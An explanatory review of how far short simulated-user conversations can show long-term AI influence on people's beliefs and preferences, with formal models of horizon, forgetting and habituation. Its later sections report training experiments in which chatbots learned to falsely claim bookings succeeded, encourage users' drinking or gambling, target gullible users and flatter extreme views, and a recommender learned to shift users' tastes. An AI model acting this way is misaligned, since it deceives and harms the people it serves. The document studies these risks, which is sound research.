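# Short simulated conversations and long-term preference change: what simulated users can show about AI influence over weeks and months

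## What a simulated episode contains and what long-term preference change involves

Conversational AI systems can influence what their users believe, approve of and want. To find out whether a system learns to do this when its training rewards it for pleasing users, researchers often have it talk to simulated users. A simulated user is a program, today usually a language model with written instructions, that plays the human side of a conversation and may also rate the AI's replies. Most of these conversations run for only a few turns, and training experiments have used episodes of one or two. The changes in people that cause the most concern, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or a slow shift in what someone wants from life, take weeks or months, which raises the question of how much such short conversations can show about them.

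A chatbot can talk to a simulated user for 20 turns in a few minutes of computing. A person who talks to the same chatbot for 20 minutes a week over three months has 13 conversations, which total a little over four hours. Three months contain about 2,200 hours, so the person spends 99.8% of the time away from the chatbot. A longer simulation would easily match the amount of talk, since a few hundred turns take little computing, but it would still leave out the rest of the three months, when the person sleeps, forgets, sees friends and does other things.

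### How a simulated user works, and why researchers use one

An episode is the stretch of interaction that a simulation runs and scores before starting over. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, has a typical design. Its simulator gives a language model a single prompt containing a task description, an optional persona, the information the user wants and the conversation so far. The model writes the user's next message, the AI system under test replies, and the cycle repeats with the reply added to the transcript. Another version of the simulator first uses a separate prompt to decide whether the user continues or stops.

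In a design like this, the instructions stay fixed and only the transcript grows. The simulated user's apparent change of mind consists of the model writing different messages when given a longer transcript. The simulation doesn't include memories fading or opinions settling over time unless the designer adds a mechanism for it.

Researchers use simulators to generate training data, to evaluate chatbots and to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, according to *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025). Simulation makes testing cheap and spares researchers from collecting extensive data from real users, as *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes. It is also fast, because a computer can run many conversations at once. Researchers can return a simulated user to its exact starting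 point and have it meet a different chatbot, which is impossible with a person. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns, however, that the behaviour may differ in later versions of a language model unless researchers keep using the same saved copy.

Safety may matter more than any of this for research on influence. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that ethical constraints keep researchers from exposing people to chatbot behaviour that might hurt them. A chatbot can learn to manipulate a simulated user without harming anyone.

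Such an episode most directly measures propensity, meaning how often an AI system shows a given behaviour. For example, it might show that a chatbot flatters the user in a third of its replies. A simulated user can show whether flattery changes the people who receive it only if it responds to flattery as people do. Designers have mostly aimed instead to have language models imitate how people interact with chatbots, which is how *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes user simulation. The toolkit *VISTA* (2026) measures realism by whether each message fits the profile, goal and knowledge in the simulated user's prompt. That check is sensible for simulating a customer with a billing problem, but a simulator could pass it and still poorly predict what would change that customer's mind.

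### Turns, sessions and calendar time

A turn is one message from the user and the AI's reply to it. A session is one uninterrupted conversation, with real time passing before the next. Calendar time is ordinary time, measured in hours and dates.

Turns are a tolerable proxy for time within a single conversation, but not across sessions. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. If all ten come up in one conversation, the user may just be curious about the subject, but if they are spread over ten weekly conversations, they may point to something more serious, even though the amount of text is about the same.

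A simulation has no built-in measure of how much time passes for the user. *VISTA* measures the computation a simulated conversation uses in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and actions per turn, rather than in elapsed time, which varies with how busy the computers are and how many jobs they run in parallel. Mitchell and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of narrative between the space a novel takes to tell a story and the time that passes inside the story. Similarly, a designer can add three weeks to a simulated user's story by writing "three weeks later" into the prompt, but the user has forgotten something only if the model goes on to write as a forgetful person would.

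### Optimisation horizon, exposure period and follow-up interval

Papers on AI influence use "long-term" for three different durations, and it is easy to take one for another.

The optimisation horizon is how far ahead an AI system is trained to increase its rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as the number of steps, *H*, over which training adds up the rewards. With *H* = 1, the system learns to maximise the reward for its next reply, while with *H* = 50 it can learn to give up some reward now for more later. If a form of influence needs at least *N* steps, a system with a horizon shorter than *N* cannot carry it out during training. The horizon cannot be longer than the episode unless the designers add an estimate of the rewards that would have come afterwards.

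The exposure period is the calendar time over which a person keeps using the AI system under study. The follow-up interval is the time between the last exposure and a later measurement. In a recontact study, researchers measure the same people again some time after the treatment ended.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ratings of single replies and then releases it. Someone uses it every day for a year, and researchers survey that person on the last day. The optimisation horizon is one turn, the exposure period is a year and the follow-up interval is zero. Suppose another team has people talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and surveys them two months later, so the exposure period is ten minutes and the follow-up interval is two months. Either team could fairly call its work long-term. But the first study shows what effects build up with daily use, not whether they would last if the person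 stopped. The second shows how long the effects of one short conversation last, but doesn't test repeated use.

Neither design shows whether the system was steering towards the result. A chatbot that plans only one turn ahead can still change someone over a year by doing the same thing every day.

### Beliefs, attitudes and preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something roughly as taking it to be true. Beliefs differ from wants, but people need both to act. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Psychologists use "attitude" to mean a summary evaluation of something, favourable or unfavourable, and surveys usually measure attitudes by asking how far people agree with a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*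 (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "*A* prefers *X* to *Y*".

An accountant who talks over her career with a chatbot may come to believe that hospitals are short of nurses. She may also come to think better of nursing as a profession, which is a change of attitude, or to prefer training as a nurse to staying in accountancy, which is a change of preference. These changes needn't happen together, since plenty of people admire nursing but would rather do something else.

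How long a change in preference lasts also depends on its cause. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, they can shift because beliefs, values or tastes shift. If the accountant's new preference depends entirely on her beliefs about shortages, one newspaper article could reverse it in an afternoon. If she has discovered that she likes looking after people, correcting a single fact won't reverse the preference, because it doesn't depend on one.

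Preferences also differ in depth. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts them into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to some outcome, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. "Long-term preference change" could refer to a change in any of these layers. Evidence of a change in wants, such as feeling like chatting with an AI more often than a month ago, does not by itself show a change in values, such as a new view of what friendship is for.

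Formal models can ignore the distinctions between preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues combine all three in one "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does. Experimenters have to choose something to measure, and most studies measure attitudes or rely on self-reports, so there is less evidence about preferences themselves. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that existing work on AI persuasion "overwhelmingly measures people's attitudes, not their behaviour".

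Choices come closer to preferences, and a few researchers do record them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the outcome is whether people choose an AI or a human to share their feelings with. Even a choice is imperfect evidence, because it depends on beliefs as well as wants. Stated preferences have the further weakness that people may give the answer that sounds respectable or comes to mind most easily, as *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) discusses. Kanwal and Tran review research in which the wording and order of questions shape the preferences that people express, so surveying participants every week can itself alter their answers.

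### How effects last, weaken or grow

Researchers report effects on yes-or-no outcomes in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40% of one group signs a petition and 52% of another does, the effect is 12 percentage points. For ratings on a scale, they often use standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations means the group's average moved by a fifth of that spread.

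Retention is the share of an immediate effect that remains after a stated interval. Suppose that people leaving a documentary are 10 percentage points more likely to say they will eat less meat than people who did not watch it, and that a month later the gap is 4 points. Retention after a month is 40%. Both measurements need a comparison group, since everyone's opinions drift. Retention is unreliable when the immediate effect is close to zero, because a small error in measuring that effect can change the percentage greatly. It can exceed 100% if the effect grows after the treatment ends.

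When the same influence is repeated, the response to it can weaken, which is called habituation, or strengthen, which is called sensitisation. *Synaptic Modifications*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, illustrates habituation with fireworks, which make people jump at the first bang but not at later ones. An example of sensitisation is a dripping tap that someone hardly notices on Monday and cannot bear by Friday. (Neuroscientists also use "sensitisation" more narrowly, for the way one painful or alarming event heightens the response to other things.) Both processes can happen at once. In the startle reflex, they develop independently and together produce the observed response, according to the review *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment*. A response that stays flat over time could therefore be the result of the two processes offsetting each other.

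The timing of the repetitions matters. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, list ten standard features of habituation, several of which concern the gaps between repetitions. A weakened response recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while. The response falls faster when repetition is more frequent, and also after several rounds of repetition and recovery. Some forms of habituation last for days or weeks. If compliments from a chatbot follow the same rules, packing 13 weekly sessions into one sitting would distort the result in both directions, because the simulated user could neither recover between sessions nor develop the kind of habituation that builds up across them. They may not follow these rules, since psychologists worked out most of these features on simple responses to simple stimuli, and a conversation with a chatbot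 is neither simple nor the same each time.

### What happens between sessions

A person who talks with an AI every week has experiences between conversations that a single continuous episode leaves out. Some of these weaken a conversation's effect and others strengthen it, so the effect after three months may be smaller or larger than the effect at the end of a short episode.

- People forget. The classic forgetting curve, which Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, reproduced, covers intervals from 20 minutes to 31 days, and a 20-turn simulation is over before the shortest of them. Meanwhile the simulated user's prompt holds every earlier message word for word. Forgetting what the chatbot said is not quite the same as losing its influence, though, since a person can forget an argument and keep the opinion.
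- They sleep, about 90 times in three months. Sleep helps to consolidate recent memories, moving them into long-term storage on the account that Guttesen, Harrington and colleagues (2025), in *Memory consolidation during sleep*, examine.
- They talk to other people. The accountant's husband may laugh at the nursing idea, or he may have been hoping for years that she would leave her job.
- They come across other information, in the news, at work or from a different chatbot. Some of it contradicts what they heard and some repeats it.
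- They act on the advice and see what happens. A week of volunteering on a ward will teach the accountant things that no conversation contained. Acting can also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, and in which they persist with a failing plan because they have already put so much into it.
- Their circumstances and goals change for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot. Time alone can be enough: people often plan to wait for a better reward while it is still far off, then take the quick one when the moment arrives.
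- They decide whether to come back. A simulator can have a rule for ending a conversation, but the next episode begins because the researcher's program starts it. A person who finds the chatbot tiresome stops opening it, and one who likes it may double the time spent on it. People thus set their own dose, and those still talking to the chatbot in the third month are disproportionately the ones it suited.

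## Formal models: how horizon, decay and habituation decide what influence adds up to

How much a person changes over months of talking to an AI system depends on what the system has learned to do and on how the effects of separate conversations combine. Researchers have simple mathematical models of both. The models include no data on people talking to chatbots, so they can't be used to estimate how large the effects are, but they show which quantities remain unknown after a short episode.

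### Reward functions that the AI can change

Reinforcement learning normally treats its task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. In the "dynamic reward" version by Carroll and colleagues, the person also has a cognitive state that the AI's actions can change, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The same reply can therefore score high in March and low in May if the person's cognitive state has changed in between.

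One example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him one or leave him alone. Leaving him alone scores 10 points. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 but converts him, and from then on he awards 100 points for each one he sees. Converting Bob therefore totals −100 points over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three, while leaving him alone totals 10, 20 and 30. A system that learns to maximise the total will convert Bob if its horizon is three steps or more, and otherwise leave him alone.

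This assumes that Bob scores each action from the point of view he held just before it. If he scores it from his point of view afterwards, converting him can raise the reward even with a horizon of one step, because he has already been converted when he gives the score. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles this second case, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A simulated user that rates a reply after reading it is in the same position. Even a one-turn episode can therefore reward influence, if the influence takes effect within a single reply and raises the rating.

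### How the horizon changes what pays

Clickbait is a more familiar case of influence with an immediate reward. A misleading headline gets a click now but erodes the user's trust, which reduces clicks later. A recommender with a horizon of one step always serves the clickbait, because the lost clicks fall outside its horizon. With a longer horizon, it gets more clicks overall by serving real news. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

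A habit of heavy use, such as opening an app every evening, may take weeks to form, and most of the reward comes afterward. Training with a one-step horizon doesn't reward a recommender for building such a habit, but training with a long horizon might. An engineer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could therefore end up with a system that encourages compulsive use. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and regard it as an open question whether real recommenders have learned harmful strategies of this kind.

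They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which the person can change only once and never changes back. If the average score per step after the change is even slightly higher than the best the system could get without it, then changing the person is the best policy for any sufficiently long horizon. Intuitively, the system loses points once to make the change but keeps gaining from it afterwards. If changing someone's mind loses 50 points and then gains half a point per turn, the system breaks even after 100 turns. In a 20-turn simulation, the same influence would look like a loss of 40 points.

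The benefit need not last, though. In another of their examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, then 8, and keeps falling by one point per step, eventually below zero. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so researchers who trained one system on 5-step episodes and another on 20-step episodes would miss the incentive both times. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is the better policy at every odd horizon and no even one. They expect real cases to be more regular, but a result at one horizon doesn't show what happens at another.

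### What a short episode cannot reward

If influence increases reward only after step *H*, training on episodes of *H* steps cannot reinforce it. Suppose researchers train a chatbot on 20-turn episodes and find that it does not try to foster dependence. If fostering dependence increases reward only after hundreds of turns, the training could not have reinforced it, so the finding is no evidence about how the chatbot would behave if its rewards depended on what users did months later. It is still good evidence about influence that increases reward within 20 turns.

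The end of an episode can also produce bad behaviour that an open-ended relationship would not. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can either earn a steady reward at each step or take a larger one and earn nothing afterwards. In a fixed-length episode, the best plan is to collect the steady reward until the last step, then take the larger one. A system that always plans at least two steps ahead and never reaches a last step keeps collecting the steady reward. If a chatbot in a simulation turns manipulative on the final turn, researchers should check whether it would have done so had the conversation continued.

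A recommender trained on short episodes can still account for later effects if its reward includes an estimate of their value, which is an important exception to the rule about episode length. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) breaks an online shop's monthly result into the reward per recommendation, the recommendations per session and the sessions per month. A recommender that treats each session as a separate episode ignores its effect on the number of sessions. In the paper's illustration, such a recommender makes a sale in every session, but customers start fewer sessions. The paper therefore adds a bonus at the end of each session, equal to the estimated value of everything that will follow. With a perfectly accurate bonus, even a system that planned only one step ahead would choose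 as well as one that planned for the whole month.

Counting the turns in an episode is therefore not enough to establish the optimisation horizon. If a company rewards its chatbot at the end of a ten-turn conversation for the predicted chance that the user will still be subscribed in six months, the horizon is closer to six months than to ten turns. But the company needs a source for that prediction. Mazoure and colleagues estimate theirs from the records of a recommender already in use, and a short simulation produces no such records.

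### Twelve weekly sessions: a worked example

The other half of the problem is what happens in the person. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that someone has one session a week with a chatbot, and that the first session moves an attitude by 1 point on a 100-point scale. Let *r* be retention per week, so that with *r* = 0.5 half of any effect is gone a week later. Let *h* be the force of each session relative to the one before. With *h* = 1 every session is equally strong, with *h* below 1 the person habituates, and with *h* above 1 the person becomes sensitised. Immediately after the twelfth session, the total change is

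r¹¹ + r¹⁰h + r⁹h² + … + rh¹⁰ + h¹¹

or, more compactly, the sum of r^(11−k) × h^k for *k* from 0 to 11. The term r¹¹ is what remains of the first session, which had its full force but has faded for 11 weeks. The term h¹¹ is the twelfth session, which has had no time to fade but comes after 11 rounds of habituation.

| Case | *r* | *h* | After 1 session | After 12 sessions | Four weeks after the last session |
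|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forgetting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| Slow forgetting | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| No forgetting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Slow forgetting with habituation | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

All four cases look identical after one session. Repeating the one-session experiment with ten thousand more people or simulated users would measure the 1-point effect more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the effect will grow to 2 points or 12.

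If the sessions went on indefinitely without habituation, the total influence would approach a ceiling of 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 points for fast forgetting and 20 for slow forgetting. By week 12, the total has almost reached the ceiling with fast forgetting but is less than halfway there with slow forgetting. When slow forgetting and habituation combine, the total peaks at about 2.5 points in weeks 6 and 7, then falls because the later sessions are too weak to replace what fades. With mild sensitisation, later sessions have more influence, and the total after 12 sessions is 17.3 points (*r* = 0.95, *h* = 1.1).

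To limit influence, Kanwal and Tran propose capping both how much a person's preferences shift in any single step and how much they shift in total over a longer horizon. A cap of 1 point per session alone would allow every row in the table, including the one that reaches 12.

Advertising researchers have used similar formulas for decades. In the Nerlove-Arrow model of 1962, which *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (2018) treats as a standard starting point, spending on adverts adds to a stock of "goodwill" and forgetting steadily reduces it. This is essentially the formula above with *h* = 1. Some evidence suggests that changes in users do level off in this way. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, followed Google users after ten changes to the search adverts they saw. In each group, users' readiness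 to click on adverts moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Fast forgetting and habituation both produce curves of that shape, so they are hard to tell apart.

### Telling forgetting from habituation

After 12 sessions, the person with fast forgetting has moved 2.0 points and the person with slow forgetting and habituation has moved 2.1, a difference no ordinary survey could detect. The fast forgetter loses half the effect every week and the next session makes up the loss, while the other person keeps most of what the early sessions did and barely responds to the later ones. If both stop using the chatbot, four weeks later the fast forgetter has 0.12 points of the change left and the other person still has 1.7.

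Measuring more often helps with this pair, because at week 6 the totals are 2.0 and 2.5, but it doesn't always help. The formula gives the same answer if *r* and *h* swap values, so a person with *r* = 0.5 and *h* = 1 has the same total after every session as a person with *r* = 1 and *h* = 0.5. Both go from 1 point to 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. A researcher who surveyed them after each of a hundred sessions would see no difference, but four weeks after the last session, the first person would have lost nearly all of the change and the second none of it.

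A researcher can distinguish forgetting from habituation after a period without exposure. In principle the ordinary week between sessions is long enough, if the researcher also measures just before each session. By then the person who forgets has dropped from 2 points to 1, while the person who habituates is still at 2. A longer break makes the gap larger and easier to detect, which is the reason to build a withdrawal period into a study.

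Even with a firm estimate of *h*, we would not know its cause. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for several well-known psychological effects, including mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Each exposure moves a person's preference a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards what they have just seen. If that fraction is a half and the content never changes, each step is half the size of the last, exactly as with *r* = 1 and *h* = 0.5. But here the steps shrink because the person has almost come round to the chatbot's message, not because they are bored with it. Different content might move them just as strongly as the first session did. Curmei and colleagues caution that their formulas need testing against real data before anyone relies on them.

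The difficulty also arises in practice with advertising data. Naik, Mantrala and Sawyer (1998), in *Planning Media Schedules in the Presence of Dynamic Advertising Quality*, extended the Nerlove-Arrow model so that adverts lose force when viewers see them too often and recover it during breaks. They fitted the extended model to records of public awareness of a breakfast cereal and a brand of milk chocolate. It did not fit decisively better than the original, which includes forgetting but not this loss of force. Yet in the original model, the timing of a fixed budget does not affect total awareness, while in the extended model, advertising in bursts increases it.

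Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina (2024) describe a closely related confusion in *Your MMM is Broken*. Sales data often fit two models equally well, one with diminishing returns to extra spending and one in which the effectiveness of advertising drifts over time. If a firm's spending only ever rises, for example, each level of spending occurs at only one time, so nobody can tell whether the level or the timing was responsible for the result. A fixed weekly schedule of sessions has the same weakness, since the number of sessions and the number of weeks rise together. Dew and colleagues recommend experiments that break the usual spending pattern, because the two models then make different predictions.

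A single simulated episode is even less informative than a weekly schedule. It has no second session and no gap, so it cannot be used to identify *r* or *h*. A simulated user may respond less and less warmly over 20 turns, but that is habituation within one conversation, and it could reverse by the following week. Adding a gap to the simulation isn't enough by itself, because *r* would then reflect the assumptions of the designer or the output of the language model. For real people, *r* has to be estimated from recontact studies, and *h* from trials in which people use a chatbot for weeks.

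### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts repetitions but leaves out the time between them, when habituation can wear off. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) includes this recovery in a model of advertising. Each advert has a benefit that depends on how many came before it, minus a penalty for each earlier advert. The penalties shrink as time passes. The best schedule spaces the adverts almost evenly if the penalties fade quickly, but puts more of them at the very beginning and the very end if they fade slowly.

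Thresholds are another omission. Dew and colleagues note that advertising researchers most often assume an S-shaped response, in which spending has little effect below some level and diminishing returns above it. People's decisions can work similarly. Suppose the accountant who is thinking about nursing will apply for a course once her attitude has moved 5 points. She applies in week 6 if she forgets slowly, but never applies if she forgets quickly, even after ten years of weekly sessions. In either case, an experimenter who recorded only applications would see no effect for the first five weeks.

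The formula also assumes that a session's force doesn't depend on how far the person has already moved. Sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with whatever the user believes, may break that assumption by agreeing more strongly as the user's belief gets stronger. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tests this with simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. These users became more than 99% certain of something false significantly more often with a sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one. The result shows that such a spiral is possible without any irrationality on the user's part, but because the users are mathematical idealisations, it doesn't show how often this happens to people.

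How much this kind of feedback matters depends heavily on retention. Suppose each session adds an extra tenth of a point for every point the person had moved by the end of the previous one. With fast forgetting, the feedback raises the total after 12 sessions from 2.0 to 2.5 points. With slow forgetting, it raises the total from 9.2 to 15.9 points. It also removes the 20-point ceiling in the slow-forgetting case, because it adds more each week than forgetting takes away.

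Finally, the person in the example turns up every week regardless of what happened the week before. Real users choose whether to come back, and their choices affect what the system offers next. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who decide rationally whether to engage with something but then stay on impulse. The algorithm is designed to maximise the time they spend. Users can steer it towards more worthwhile content by refusing the tempting kind, but they give up some enjoyment now. Shirali proves that this is worth doing only for users who look far enough ahead. Users whose horizon is shorter than a critical length end up serving the algorithm's goal, although a small signal of disapproval, such as an extra click, can shorten the horizon they need. A user who expects the conversation to end after a few turns has little reason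 to give up enjoyment now for better content later.

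## Training experiments with simulated users

The formal models show when influencing a user would raise an AI system's reward, but not whether a system would learn to do this by trial and error. Two experiments from overlapping research teams tested this on simulated users. In the first, a recommender learned to change users' tastes, which shifted according to a rule the researchers had written. In the second, chatbots learned to get high ratings by lying to users and encouraging their bad habits, which did not require changing what users wanted.

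### A recommender that learned to move tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows each user a selection of items at every step. The user picks one, and the recommender's reward is the user's engagement, which measures how well that item matches the user's tastes. Items and tastes are both points on a circle, so a user at 130° most enjoys items at 130° and least enjoys those on the opposite side.

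The rule for changing tastes comes from an economic theory by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in which people partly choose their preferences and lean towards convenient ones. At each step, the simulated user first guesses what future selections will contain, exaggerating whatever is most common in the current one. If it is 60% cycling and 40% cookery, the user expects about 77% cycling from now on. The user then adopts tastes for the next step, and is likelier to adopt those with a higher value on this formula:

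value = 0.9 × expected enjoyment by present tastes + 0.1 × expected enjoyment by the new tastes

The user weighs keeping their present tastes against the convenience of liking what the feed already shows. Someone whose feed fills with cycling tends to become keener on cycling, because they then enjoy the feed more easily.

Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a recommender can get more engagement from users with some tastes than others. Users choose somewhat at random, but those with tastes near 80° and especially 270° choose more consistently, so a recommender can serve them better. Users' tastes tend to move towards these two attractor points. All users start at around 130°.

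The team trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step only, and another to maximise it over a long horizon. The simulated histories were ten steps long. With random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender, users drifted towards 80° and stayed fairly spread out. The long-horizon recommender gathered them near 270°, almost the opposite side of the circle. The next-step recommender pulled them the same way, but much more weakly, so influence didn't require planning ahead.

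The table shows total engagement measured against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
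| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what users ended up consuming had no value when judged by their starting tastes. The penalty in the last two rows adds the second and third measures to the reward, with the same weight as the first. With this penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both baselines but lost about 30% of its engagement. The penalty is deliberately cautious, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it will also discourage some harmless changes. For example, a recommender trained this way might never introduce anyone to a hobby they would come to love.

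A real company cannot look up its users' tastes, so the team also trained a second model to infer them from records of what users saw and picked, then used that model as the simulator for training recommenders. The penalty still worked, and the learned simulator ranked the recommenders correctly, but it made the unpenalised recommender look much safer than it was. It estimated that recommender's total score, judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83.

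In this experiment, preferences change and the change carries over from step to step because the rule makes both happen. The team chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they don't claim that real users would respond the same way. The rule also doesn't specify whether a step is an hour or a month. If tastes returned to normal overnight, the same training might have found nothing to exploit. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training will find a way to gain reward by shifting preferences if one exists within ten steps, but it doesn't show how easily people's preferences shift.

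### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, which makes them tempting to train on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what might happen. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeated the following loop until the ratings stopped rising:

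1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, starting from situations that another language model has written.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. A conversation's score is the average over its turns.
3. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies like those in the first group, and less likely to produce replies like those in the second.

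There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 starting situations between them.

- In therapy conversations, which lasted one turn, users described a problem such as drinking or gambling and a strong desire to carry on with it. The chatbot learned to encourage them, sometimes with practical advice.
- In booking conversations, which lasted two turns, users wanted a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
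- In advice conversations, also two turns long, users wondered whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, which lasted one turn, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although most went directly against the model's safety training. Gemma-2 models, including one with more than three times as many parameters, also became much more harmful.

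Not everyone in a therapy conversation would reward encouragement to keep drinking, so Williams and colleagues made most users "non-gameable", meaning that they did not reward harmful replies, and a minority "gameable". The background notes for gameable users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible, so other differences between the two groups were enough to tell them apart.

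The behaviour was hard to remove. Adding conventional safety data made little difference, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the filtering led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead talk users out of making them, which is harder to spot.

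### Gaming a rating or changing a person

A therapy conversation in this experiment consists of one message, one reply and one rating. The gameable user starts the conversation wanting to keep smoking and rates approving replies highly. The chatbot can therefore get a high rating without changing the user's preferences, and the episode ends before any change could have consequences.

In the advice conversations, the chatbot comes closer to changing the user. After its first reply, a language model estimates how likely the user is to take the risky action, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who take the action have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore learns to cause an action that can raise its rating one turn later. But the researchers built the good experience into the simulation, which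 they acknowledge is unrealistic, and they don't simulate what the user wants or does after the second turn.

Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" for this behaviour because the chatbot exploits flaws in how users give ratings. They thought an existing term, "feedback tampering", fit deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing a person's preferences or values. Their experiment provides strong evidence that training on immediate approval can produce manipulative behaviour, but very little about lasting preference change.

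It does suggest how short-sighted ratings could lead to long-term harm. People may approve of a reply long before its bad effects appear. A smoker who likes being told that one more cigarette won't matter gives the reply a thumbs-up today, and any damage to their health comes too late to change the rating. A system trained on such ratings only has to learn what people like to hear, and the harm can build up without the training measuring it.

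The team also tried longer horizons, of up to ten steps, and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. But the training was unstable at those lengths, and they concluded that their method didn't optimise well enough over many steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

### More recent training

Researchers have since built much better simulated users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from cooperative users with a clear task to vague, emotional ones with personalities. UserRL, one framework it covers, includes persuasion exercises. However, the length of time simulated has increased less than the realism of the users.

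Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users on real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private thought about the chatbot's last reply and rates that reply from 1 to 5. These ratings correlate moderately with those of real people, at about 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The team then used the ratings to train a small chatbot. The share of requirements it met on a test of everyday requests rose from 29% to 41%, and the training took less than half the computation needed with a separate model as judge.

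The training conversations were three turns long, and the reward was the average rating across them. The instructions limited the private thoughts to things a person could check by glancing at the reply, such as its format or whether it answered every part of the question. This limit is sensible if the aim is to imitate users, but it gives the simulated user the same weakness that Williams and colleagues exploited, since a false report of a successful booking would pass such a check.

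Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, use a much longer history. Their simulator, trained on records from a Chinese short-video platform, predicts a user's response to a new item from up to 150 of that user's past reactions. During training, the recommender proposes eight items for the same user at the same moment, and its reward for each is the star rating the simulator predicts. On film reviews, the simulator's predicted rewards correlated at 0.70 with people's actual ratings.

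Li and colleagues keep the history fixed so that the eight predictions are comparable. But because the user stays the same while each item is scored, there is also no reward for changing the user. Although the simulator may be given 150 past events, the optimisation horizon is a single recommendation.

After training, the team tested the recommender by running it against the simulator for ten turns in a row, adding each simulated reaction to the history. The recommender collected more reward than the alternatives. The team states that this test measures consistency with the simulator, not real long-term satisfaction. Errors may also compound, because each prediction relies on earlier ones.

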